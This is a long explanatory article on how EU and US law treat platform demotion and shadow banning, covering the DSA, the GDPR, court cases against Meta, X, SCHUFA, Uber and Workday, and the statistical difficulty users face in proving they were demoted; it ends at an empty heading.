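In the European Union, a platform that demotes a post because it considers the content illegal or against its own rules must explain the demotion to the post's author. This duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people further rights when a fully automated decision seriously affects them, whatever the reason for the decision. Courts in Belgium and the Netherlands have applied these laws to hidden restrictions on Facebook and X.

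### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA defines content moderation as activity aimed in particular at illegal content or at information that conflicts with a platform's terms and conditions. The definition includes measures that affect the visibility of such material, "such as demotion, demonetisation, disabling of access to, or removal thereof". The law therefore treats demotion of such material as moderation, even though the platform carries it out through its ranking system.

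Article 14 requires platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, what restrictions they may place on users' content and what tools they use, including algorithmic decision-making. They must enforce these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for fundamental rights such as freedom of expression.

Article 17 requires a notice in each particular case. A platform that restricts a user's content as illegal or contrary to its terms must send that user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons, and the article names demotion alongside removal. The duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, so the platform cannot wait for the user to ask. The statement has to cover:

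- the type of restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and which countries it covers
- the facts behind it, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the content
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or the term that the content broke, and why
- the ways to challenge the restriction

Platforms must also submit these statements to a public database. In a few cases a platform need not notify the user, such as when it does not have the user's contact details or when the user sent "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (roughly, spam).

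The list does not include the size of the reduction. A platform could tell two authors that it had reduced their posts' visibility, even if one post had lost 5% of its ranking score and the other 90%. But Article 17 also requires the information to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so an author could argue that a platform should disclose the multiplier if it knows it.

Under Article 20, platforms other than small firms must run a free complaints system that covers restrictions on visibility as well as removals. Users have at least six months to complain, starting on the day the platform informs them of the decision. If the platform demotes a post secretly, that period never starts, so users do not lose the right to complain by failing to notice in time. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform cannot leave those decisions entirely to software.

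Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must take part in good faith, and it pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body cannot impose a binding settlement, and either side can still go to court.

### Demotions that need no notice

These individual rights all depend on the platform's reason for acting. A post can lose rank for many reasons besides illegality or a breach of the platform's terms, and in those cases Article 17 requires no notice, however many readers the author loses.

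| Why the post ranks lower | Does Article 17 require a notice? |
|---|---|
| A classifier finds that it breaks the platform's rule on hate speech | Yes |
| The model predicts that this viewer will not click on it | No |
| The author has already appeared twice in this viewer's feed | No |
| The platform has cut the weight of a reaction that the post attracts | No |
| The platform prefers not to recommend posts on this subject, though it allows them | Disputed |

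The disputed case covers much of what platforms call borderline content. A platform could argue that such posts comply with its terms and are just less suitable for recommendation. A post's author could reply that the DSA defines terms and conditions as all clauses, whatever their name or form, that govern the contract between the platform and its users. A published guideline against recommending certain posts would then be one of the terms, and any post it covers would conflict with those terms.

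Article 14 strengthens the author's argument. A platform that left the guideline out of its terms to avoid sending notices would be restricting users' content under a rule it had failed to disclose.

A change to the ranking formula, such as Facebook's cut to the weight of its "Angry" reaction, would not entitle anyone to a statement of reasons. Article 27 of the DSA does require platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems. An author can learn from these parameters that reactions affect ranking, but not what happened to a particular post.

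### When an automated decision is serious enough

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if they need them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

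Articles 13 and 14 also require a company to tell people that it makes decisions of this kind and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information and a copy of their personal data.

These rights depend on how much the decision affects the person and, unlike Article 17 of the DSA, apply whether or not a post broke a rule. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) relied on guidelines by European data protection authorities, which say the effects must be great or important enough to deserve attention. A decision can qualify if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or if its effects last a long time. A 5% cut in one post's score would rarely qualify. The GDPR also protects only natural persons, so a newspaper or a charity cannot use Article 22 to challenge the demotion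 of its page. A mild demotion that results from the ranking formula will therefore usually fall outside both laws.

### The Ghent ruling against Meta

In a case brought by Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, the Court of Appeal in Ghent considered on 3 June 2024 whether reduced reach could be serious enough. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) summarises the judgment.

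In early 2021 Meta restricted Vandendriessche's Facebook pages, citing hate speech, endorsement of dangerous individuals and hate organisations, and bullying. It deleted posts, put warnings on his page, and imposed a shadowban that lowered the page's organic reach, the number of people who saw his posts without paid advertising. He sued for breach of contract, political discrimination and unlawful profiling. A lower court held that Belgian courts had no jurisdiction, but the Court of Appeal took the case. While the case was pending, he obtained an interim order requiring Meta to lift the shadowban or pay €1,000 an hour.

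In its final judgment, the court held that he could not invoke the right to freedom of expression directly against a private company, though that right could influence what good faith required of Meta under the contract. It saw no need to rule on discrimination. His argument about automation was stronger, because Meta could show human involvement in only one of the sanctions.

The court then held that only the shadowban, and not the deletions or warnings, had legal or similarly significant effects, because lower reach limited a politician's ability to spread his messages. This reverses the usual ranking, in which deletion is more severe than demotion. The result makes sense because a deletion removes one post, while a shadowban can reduce the audience for everything the page's owner publishes. But the court specified that its judgment did not automatically apply to other cases. Its reasoning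 depended on his being a politician, so someone who posts holiday photos for 50 friends would have a much weaker claim.

Meta could not rely on the exception for contracts, because no human had taken part in the decision to impose the shadowban and the politician had no way to contest it. Its privacy policy mentioned "automated processing", which the court considered too vague to tell users about automated decisions. This failure to inform users made the deletions unlawful as well, even though the court found that all but one of the deleted posts it examined had broken Facebook's rules. The remaining post was about a terrorist attack and condemned the violence.

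The court also found that Meta had breached its duty of good faith. It considered the timing and severity of the shadowban and the lack of any means to contest it. Meta told users when they broke a rule but not what penalty each violation would carry. Meta also had not restricted his paid advertising, which gave the impression that it imposed only sanctions that did not hurt it financially and could even benefit it.

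The court awarded the claimant €27,279.03 (Leerssen 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*). He had bought advertisements to reach his own followers, and the court accepted that the shadowban had made this necessary, so it used his 2021 spending on them to calculate the damage from the shadowban. It also found that the warnings had probably harmed his reputation. Counting the advertising costs let the court avoid estimating how many readers he had lost, for which there was no baseline, but this method works only for people who paid to replace their lost reach and can document the cost.

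The politician lost on whether the shadowban had continued after 2021. He produced figures showing that his organic reach had risen after that year but remained well below its 2020 level. Meta presented evidence that it had lifted the restriction and argued that reach depends on factors such as the type of content, how often someone posts and how followers respond. In 2021 it had also made a platform-wide change that reduced the distribution of social content. The court was persuaded and held that he had not proved that the shadowban continued, departing from its interim ruling.

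His figures fitted either explanation, because a hidden penalty and a platform-wide change can reduce a page's views by the same amount. He would have needed figures from comparable pages or Meta's own records to tell them apart. The DSA did not yet apply to these events, and even now Article 17 would not require Meta to send individual notices about a platform-wide change.

### Mekić's two cases against X

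Danny Mekić, a PhD candidate at Leiden University and a paying user of X, won what Leerssen believes was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17. On 11 October 2023, Mekić posted about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. The post linked to a news report and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection software flagged the post, and X restricted his whole account without telling him. Two days later, other users told him they could not find him.

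He wrote to X at once, and also asked for the data it held about the restriction. X sent a standard reply. On 16 October it reviewed the post, concluded that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. X did not identify the post that had triggered the restriction until January 2024, in a letter from its lawyers. By then he had filed two cases in Amsterdam, one about access to his data and the other about the contract and the DSA. He represented himself in both.

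On 4 July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court decided the data access case. X had argued that the decision was not automated because humans set the parameters of its detection system. The court answered that the test is whether a human takes part in the decision to restrict an account. A later review counts as human intervention only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority to change the outcome.

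The court also found the effect on Mekić significant. He used the account to present himself professionally, so losing reach affected his work. The court added that if X had reported him to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse, he might have had trouble entering the United States. X denied making any report, and the court found no proof of one. The finding therefore rested partly on a suspicion of child abuse, which few demotions involve.

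The judge accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated, but found that X should have told Mekić about the restriction and its possible consequences when imposing it, so that he could object. The court ordered X to explain the automated decision and to hand over his "reputation scores" and labels, as well as his entries in Guano, X's chronological log of actions taken on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. The court said Mekić had not requested the algorithm itself and had no right to see it.

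A day later the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on the contract and the DSA. X admitted that it had left Mekić's account out of the suggestions shown when people tried to mention him, left his posts out of search results, and kept them out of the feeds of people who did not follow him. X argued that he could still use the main functions of the service, and that its terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The court held that those terms were unfair to consumers and that X had broken its contract.

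X then argued that Article 17 did not apply because not all of its 64 million European users had searched for Mekić during the restriction. The court considered this irrelevant, since his posts had been made less visible to them anyway. The duty to send a notice therefore does not depend on a baseline or on proof that anyone searched for the account. X also argued that the article covers restrictions on specific information, not on a whole account. The court replied that reducing the visibility of an account also reduces the visibility of each post in it.

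X's last defence was that sending such notices would be disproportionate, given the number of posts on the platform. The court rejected this because X had not substantiated it and because the DSA places additional duties on large platforms. Leerssen rejects it on the broader ground that Article 17 contains no general exception for disproportionate effort. The court left slightly more room for the argument, since it said that X had the burden of showing that notice would be disproportionate. A platform with detailed evidence of the effort required might try the argument again. Leerssen can imagine judges exempting the least significant measures one day, but considers this a remote worry while platforms so often fail to send notices at all.

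None of X's messages met the standard. The first did not mention a restriction. X said it had sent a general message about child exploitation in November, but that message contained nothing specific to Mekić. The January letter described the restriction but not its extent or the ways to challenge it. By "extent" the court may have meant the features X had excluded the account from. Another court could apply the same criticism to a demotion notice that omits the size of the demotion.

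The consequences for X were small. The court found a breach of Article 17 but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the lack of notice. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, writes that the court "declared" the violation, but the order's only declaration concerns the contract. Mekić received €162.43 in costs and $1.87, which matches six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. A user with a free account would have had no subscription fee to recover. The court also ordered X to give Mekić a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 a day if it did not.

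### How much of the log X had to show

X gave Mekić the Guano notes but redacted large parts of them as trade secrets, and appealed. Leiden University (2025) reported that the parties were back in court in March 2025. That month, the Dutch consumer and markets regulator declined Mekić's request to take action against X. Members of parliament objected that the regulator had declined partly because of the pending lawsuit. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied that the regulator may take such a lawsuit into account when it sets priorities (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*).

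Before ruling on 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes itself and examined X's reasons section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already approved this approach in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Schjødt's *Privacy corner*, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

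| Part of the notes | Could X withhold it? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for content unsuitable for work | No | X could not explain how showing them to this user would help anyone get around its systems |
| Advertising labels | No | They showed a level of reliability and not how the system worked |
| Spam labels | No | They were few and partly out of date, and X showed no concrete risk |
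| Account security data | No | They differed little from what the user already knew |
| Technical data | No | X gave only general objections |
| Employees' names | Yes | They were other people's personal data, and the user did not want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes | They could show operators of bots how fast X reacts, and the date was enough for the user |

The ruling makes it much harder for a platform to black out a moderation log by citing secrecy in general terms. It took effect immediately. Van Bruggen regards it as an application of existing law, not a new interpretation. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion for the appeal, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos argued that Guano data show only the results of moderation and give no direct insight into its logic. That made disclosure safer for X but limits what a user can learn. Like X's downloadable list of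 labels, a log may omit demotions that involve no label.

Another limit on access requests is that companies can challenge the user's motives. In the first Mekić case, X pointed out that Mekić was a journalist and researcher who might write about its systems, but the court found no abuse of his rights. In March 2026 the Court of Justice held that a company may refuse even a first request in some circumstances, for instance if it is part of a deliberate attempt to generate a compensation claim (Goodwin's *Weaponising Access Rights* (2026)). This gives companies a stronger basis for such challenges, though a user who really wants to know about a restriction should still get an answer.

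### Proof and the Commission's case against Meta

In both the Ghent and Amsterdam cases, the platform admitted the restrictions for which the court held it liable. Meta disputed only that its shadowban had continued after 2021, and the user lost on that point. The judgments are therefore a much better guide to what a platform owes a user after a restriction it admits than to how a user could prove a demotion it denies.

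Leerssen explains why Mekić was in a better position than most. Anyone can search for an account's name and see whether it appears, but there is no such test for a demotion in other people's feeds. X had also kept his posts out of strangers' feeds, which he could hardly have shown from his own screen. The search delisting led him to complain, and X confirmed the restriction in feeds. If X had only lowered his posts in those feeds, he might never have had a reason to complain. Plaintiffs have an easier task when everyone can see the breach. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) describes one such case, a Dutch case over how hard Meta made it to choose a feed without profiling.

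Regulators can demand internal data that users cannot. The European Commission is investigating a demotion policy as part of proceedings it opened against Meta under the DSA on 30 April 2024. The policy is Meta's "political content approach", which, in the Commission's words as reproduced by EUbusiness, "demotes political content in the recommender systems of Instagram and Facebook". According to Leerssen, the investigation covers compliance with Article 17 and with the rules on transparency and redress.

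The Commission has not yet answered the question about demotion in the findings it has issued since. Its preliminary findings of October 2025 in these proceedings dealt with other matters, including researchers' access to data and users' ability to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*). Meta denies breaking the law (Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). The Commission issued further preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, but in separate proceedings that it opened on 16 May 2024.

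The policy directly tests the disputed case under Article 17, because Meta allows political posts but demotes them for their subject. If the Commission decides that the article applies, Meta will have to send a statement of reasons to the author of every post it demotes under the policy. If the article does not apply, a platform could reduce the reach of an entire subject without notifying the people who write about it.

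## When does a score or a ranking count as a decision elsewhere?

Lenders, ride-hailing companies and employers also use systems that act by degree. A borrower gets a credit score, a driver gets fewer trips, and a job applicant appears lower on a recruiter's list. In each field, courts or legislators have had to work out whether such an act is definite enough for the law to address.

### Credit scores

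SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to share her data with her and erase some of it. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the lending decisions.

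If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. The lender made a decision but generally would not have known how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as making a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone.

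The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. It considered the effect significant because the German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

A score can therefore count as a decision before anyone has approved or refused an application. But SCHUFA's score qualified because banks nearly always refused applicants with low scores, and according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depends heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. If a bank gave the score a 20% weight and also checked the applicant's income and existing debts, a low score would make refusal more likely without determining the outcome. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The case also involved a refusal, not worse terms. If a bank charged a low scorer 7% interest instead of 5%, that person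 would pay about €200 more in the first year of a €10,000 loan, and a court would still have to decide whether that was significant.

In 2025 the same court ruled on what a company must explain once a score counts as a decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 22/25* (2025). The central requirement is to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in Datenschutz-Notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

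Giving people a complicated formula does not meet this standard. The judgment suggests that a company could tell them how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation suits graded acts well. A platform could tell an author that a post scored 0.40 with a spam label and would have scored 0.80 without it. The author would then know the size of the penalty, but not how many readers the post lost because of it.

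### Ride allocation

Drivers for Uber and Ola, two ride-hailing companies, asked for information about the automated systems that managed them. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that automated allocation and pricing affected drivers significantly, because they influence what drivers earn, and ordered the companies to explain how these systems worked. A lower court had found in 2021 that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers had no significant effect on drivers. A single match does matter little, since a driver who misses one trip may get another within minutes.

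The two courts differed mainly in what they counted. If a driver earns €500 a week and an allocation system reduces this by 20%, the driver loses €100 a week, or €5,200 a year, but no single trip accounts for the loss. A court will find a significant effect if it looks at the driver's income, but not if it looks at each trip separately.

The drivers' organisations also won a parallel case about Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not fully complied with that ruling and owed €584,000 in penalties. The threat of such penalties gives companies a reason to answer, but only after a driver has won in court.

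The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes some of these protections general. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers automated systems that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting people who work through apps, including decisions about access to assignments and the price of each one. A company therefore cannot avoid these duties by having a human approve the software's recommendations, as it might under Article 22.

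The directive treats mild and severe acts differently:

- Workers must learn, before any dispute, which main parameters the system uses and how important each one is.
- They can obtain an explanation of any decision that the system takes or supports, and ask for a review of it.
- If the company restricts, suspends or closes an account, or does something equally harmful, a human must make the decision and the worker must get written reasons.
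- At least every two years, the company must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, with workers' representatives taking part.

A driver who gets 20% fewer offers would usually have to suspect that something was wrong and ask for an explanation. The evaluation carried out every two years could reveal a problem even if no driver had suspected it, for example that drivers who work only at weekends get worse offers than others.

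### Job applicants ranked by software

In the United States, the leading case concerns Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

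Workday argues, much as SCHUFA did, that it supplies software and recruiters decide whom to reject. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 the court also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday is headquartered there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

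In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to sue together for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. To belong to the group, applicants must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. This wording covers graded acts, so an applicant moved from 10th to 40th place by the software could qualify even if a human sent the rejection.

Yet few applicants can tell whether they were scored. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that no evidence shows its features scored most of those who joined. It says that 112 of the employers they applied to had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the filings, notes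 that these are the company's arguments and not findings by the court. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

If Workday's description is accurate, applicants cannot detect a ranking from its results, much as an author cannot detect a demotion from a view count. That would not show that the software was fair. The records that could settle the matter belong to Workday and its customers.

Discrimination law can detect small disadvantages without examining each decision by comparing groups. Under a rule of thumb in guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a difference in selection rates generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If employers interview 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, the ratio is exactly 0.8, so this 20% disadvantage does not meet the threshold. Statistical tests can detect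 smaller differences when there are many applicants. Both methods require data on the groups, but Workday says that the data obtained for the lawsuit does not include age, so the applicants' expert did not analyse it.

### American laws against shadow banning

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that directly addressed reduced reach. Florida's legislature defined a "shadow ban" as any action by a platform to "limit or eliminate the exposure" of a user or their posts, whether a person or an algorithm decides on it. The definition expressly includes acts that the user cannot readily notice, and it sets no minimum for how much exposure must be lost. Florida's law required platforms to notify the user within seven days and give a "thorough rationale". Platforms also had to tell users, on request, how many people had been shown their posts. Users would have learned their actual reach but would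 have had no baseline to compare it with.

Texas barred large platforms from "censoring" people for their viewpoints, and its definition of "censor" included "de-boost". But it required notice and an appeal only when a platform removed content. If a platform halved the audience for a Texan's post because of its viewpoint, the Texan would have had a claim but might never have known that the platform had demoted the post.

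Trade associations for the platforms challenged both laws as violations of the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But most of the justices joined an opinion stating that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own content standards to decide which posts to show in a feed and in what order. On this view, a government interferes with a platform's speech when it forbids the platform to demote posts because of their message, however small the demotion.

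The court did not rule on feeds that respond only to what users do online, without regard to content standards. The distinction resembles Leerssen's between a penalty and ordinary relevance scoring, but it has the opposite consequence. A platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules owes the author an explanation in the EU, while in the United States the same demotion is the kind of ranking that the Constitution protects most clearly. The court did not rule out disclosure duties, but judges must ask whether a duty to explain individual decisions would unduly burden the platform's expression.

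In November 2024 a federal appeals court sent the Texas case back to the trial court, where the parties would have to establish which services the law covers and how each one moderates content. Federal appeals courts have also disagreed about whether Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content, covers a platform's recommendations. In August 2024 the Third Circuit ruled on the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. It held that TikTok could not rely on Section 230 because the recommendations were the company's own expression. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 to Facebook's recommendations in a case about a racist mass shooting, and so shielded the company.

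In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, asked the public for accounts of "tech censorship", naming shadow banning and demonetisation as ways of degrading people's access to a service. The comment period closed that May. Collecting comments gave users no right to notice or appeal. The FTC acted on a related complaint in June, but its action concerned advertising rather than feeds. It allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged firm did not take part in boycotts of publishers over their political views.

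The FTC could also act against a demotion under its existing power over deceptive practices. A platform that secretly reduces someone's reach after promising never to do so may be misleading its customers. The size of the cut would matter less than the wording of the promise, and a platform could avoid the problem by promising less.

### Ranking as control over content

The plaintiffs in a German case from September 2026 objected to content that a platform had shown rather than hidden. Scammers had used the name and logo of Finanzfluss, a financial education company, and pictures of its co-founder Thomas Kehl to promote investments on Facebook and Instagram. Finanzfluss reported nearly 260 such violations in August 2024 alone, and some of the posts stayed up for up to 62 days, according to *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stan, 2026).

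Meta answered that it was a neutral host. Under the DSA, a company that stores users' content is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. The Frankfurt Regional Court rejected this defence on 16 September because Meta's feed ranking and advertising auctions gave it control over what people saw. The court named Mastodon and Bluesky to explain why chronological feeds are better protected (Penfrat, 2026).

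The Frankfurt judges followed a ruling of 16 June 2026 by the EU's top court, in a dispute partly about a driving app whose users warn each other of roadside checks. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 87/26* (2026), a provider exercises control if it uses an algorithm to determine "how and in which order of priority" information is or is not passed on. RPC's *The hosting defence* explains that merely categorising and indexing uploads to make them easier to find is not control, and that the algorithm must serve the interests of the operator or its service. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) applies the test to content that an algorithm has "promoted or demoted", and adds that losing the hosting exemption does not by itself make a platform liable.

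Meta has to stop distributing the fakes and compensate both claimants. It must also give them a list of the infringing items with the views and revenue from each, and it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for every further violation (Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). The judgment is not final. Meta says it disagrees and is considering its next steps.

The case also shows how much a platform can decide by choosing a threshold. Meta removed a suspected scam advertisement only if its system put the chance of fraud at 95% or more, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) discusses these documents. Below that level, Reuters reported, Meta charged suspicious advertisers more. This is a graded penalty, because a higher price makes an advertisement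 less likely to win an auction but does not keep it off the platform.

Critics think the courts have gone too far. *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* (Johnson, 2026) argues that algorithms rank content automatically, so ranking an advertisement does not mean knowing what is in it. In Johnson's view, the rulings would leave the fraudsters unpunished and force platforms either to know about every illegal item on their services, which is unrealistic, or to stop ranking. Without ranking, users would see irrelevant advertisements and small businesses would find it harder to reach customers.

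The point about knowledge is wrong as an account of the law, because the EU court treats knowledge and control as separate grounds. A provider with control loses the exemption even if it never becomes aware of the content, as the law firm DeBandt explains. The point is stronger as an objection to the policy, since software that predicts clicks may reveal little about whether an advertisement is fraudulent. But Meta had been warned about these particular fakes, through hundreds of reports and a letter describing how to recognise them.

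The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the June ruling could cause collateral damage to freedom of expression (Schmon, 2026, *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*). A platform that is liable for whatever it ranks has a reason to remove doubtful posts, including lawful ones, or push them far down the feed. A rule meant to make platforms answer for ranking could therefore lead them to demote more posts.

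### Which tests could catch a 20% demotion?

Suppose a platform secretly reduces one user's reach by 20%, from 1,000 views per post to 800, and the user can prove it.

| Test | Main example | Would it help this user? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance by others | SCHUFA | Only if the loss is also significant |
| Significant effect | Uber and Ola | Probably, if the user's income depends on reach; otherwise rarely |
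| Comparison between groups | Workday | Not alone, but possibly as part of a group that the law protects |
| Expression | *Moody* | No; it tends to protect the platform |
| Control | Frankfurt | No; it helps people harmed by what the platform shows |

Reliance on a classifier's score is easy to establish on a platform, because the ranking software applies the score automatically. The score would then count as the decision, but the user would still have to show that losing 200 views per post had a significant effect. Treating the score as the decision would be most useful if an outside company supplied it, since the user could then demand an explanation from that company as well.

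As in the Ghent case, that depends on who the user is. A freelance journalist who finds clients through the platform could compare the loss to a driver's lost income, especially if the loss lasted a year, but someone who posts for friends could not. Only Florida's definition of a shadow ban would cover both users regardless of the harm. However, the *Moody* opinion makes it doubtful that a state can enforce its rules against demotions that apply a platform's content standards.

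## Can the person affected prove that it happened?

Suppose a creator suspects that a platform has been reducing the reach of their posts since a certain date, and has only their own view counts as evidence. They can compare their posts' views before and after that date. Whether this works depends on how many posts there are, how much their views normally vary and how large the cut is.

### One creator's view counts

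A few posts usually do far better than the rest, so it makes sense to compare the logarithms of the view counts. On this scale, cutting reach by a fraction *c* lowers every post by the same amount, −ln(1 − *c*). If the logarithm of views has a standard deviation of *σ*, the number of posts the creator needs on each side of the date is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² *σ*² / [ln(1 − *c*)]²

Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real cut. If *σ* is 1 and the creator's median post gets 1,000 views, about two-thirds of their posts will get between 370 and 2,700.

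| Cut in reach | Posts needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 5,970 |
| 20% | about 315 |
| 50% | about 33 |
| 90% | about 3 |

Someone who posts once a day would need 630 days of data to detect a 20% cut, but less than a week to detect a 90% cut. (In practice they would need a few more posts in the second case, because they would also have to estimate *σ* from so few.) Few platforms keep their ranking unchanged for 630 days. X, for example, raised its "not interested" penalty four times between August and December.

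The formula also optimistically assumes that each post's views are independent of the others', that the creator's audience and subjects stay the same, and that the cut applies equally to every post from a known date. A creator who doesn't know the date may try several and pick the one with the biggest drop. Twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

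Even a convincing result would show only that views fell. The politician in the Ghent case had figures showing a large drop, but he could not prove that a continuing shadowban had caused it.

### How people decide that they are shadowbanned

Nearly one in ten American social media users believes that a platform has shadowbanned them, according to Nicholas's *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*. The figure comes from a survey of 1,205 users (Built In, *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*) that Nicholas published in 2022 at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Users most often based the belief on a drop in engagement (44%) or on checking their visibility from a second account (42%), according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* recommends much the same methods, comparing a post's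 engagement with one's "normal" level and asking other people to search for the post.

A second account can reveal a ghost ban or a search ban but not a demotion. A drop in engagement can have many causes besides a restriction.

TikTok users ran into this problem after a joint venture led by American investors took over the app's US business on 22 January 2026. Users soon accused the new owners of suppressing videos about immigration raids, Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation. *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, an analysis by eight academics published in Good Authority, compared political keywords with "recipe" and "oscar". Posts on all of these subjects fell to almost zero on 25 January, when TikTok had a server outage, and then recovered. Reason (2026) reported that videos from the National Football League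 also showed zero views.

The collapse in views that day was large enough for creators to detect from a handful of posts, but only a comparison with cooking videos showed that they were wrong about the cause. That comparison could not rule out a milder intervention. The academics note that TikTok could have shadowbanned a small number of posts without visibly changing the totals. One of them, Benjamin Guinaudeau, said that without more data it was "nearly impossible to detect subtle changes" to the recommender system (NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026)).

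### Suspicions that researchers could check

Reddit offers a rare chance to compare people's suspicions with the truth. When Reddit shadowbans an account, it hides the user's posts and comments from everyone else. But moderators of individual forums can approve a hidden post, and the forum r/ShadowBan does so automatically. A bot then tells the poster whether their account is shadowbanned and which of their recent posts have disappeared.

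Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, treated each post on this forum as a suspicion of being shadowbanned. Over the decade after the forum opened in 2011, 52,539 users made 94,173 posts. Only 3,247 posts (3.4%) came from users who were in fact shadowbanned, and the suspicions in the other 96.6% were false.

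The researchers also surveyed 500 people who posted there in 2021 about what had made them suspicious. The most common reason was getting less engagement than they expected (16%). Others had noticed a missing post (10.6%) or comment (6.2%), and 5.5% thought they had written something controversial or antagonistic. Only 2.7% said their profile was invisible to a friend or in a private browser window, which is much better evidence. Some people reported technical glitches that a shadowban could not have caused.

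The 96.6% figure overstates how often these users were wrong about being secretly moderated. Reddit also removes individual posts without notice, so someone with a clean account could still have lost a post that way. People can also post on the forum out of curiosity. The study also leaves out shadowbanned users who never suspected anything, since they had no reason to visit the forum. Still, it shows that people often misjudge even a total, account-wide ban, which should be much easier to notice than a 20% demotion.

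### When the platform denies it

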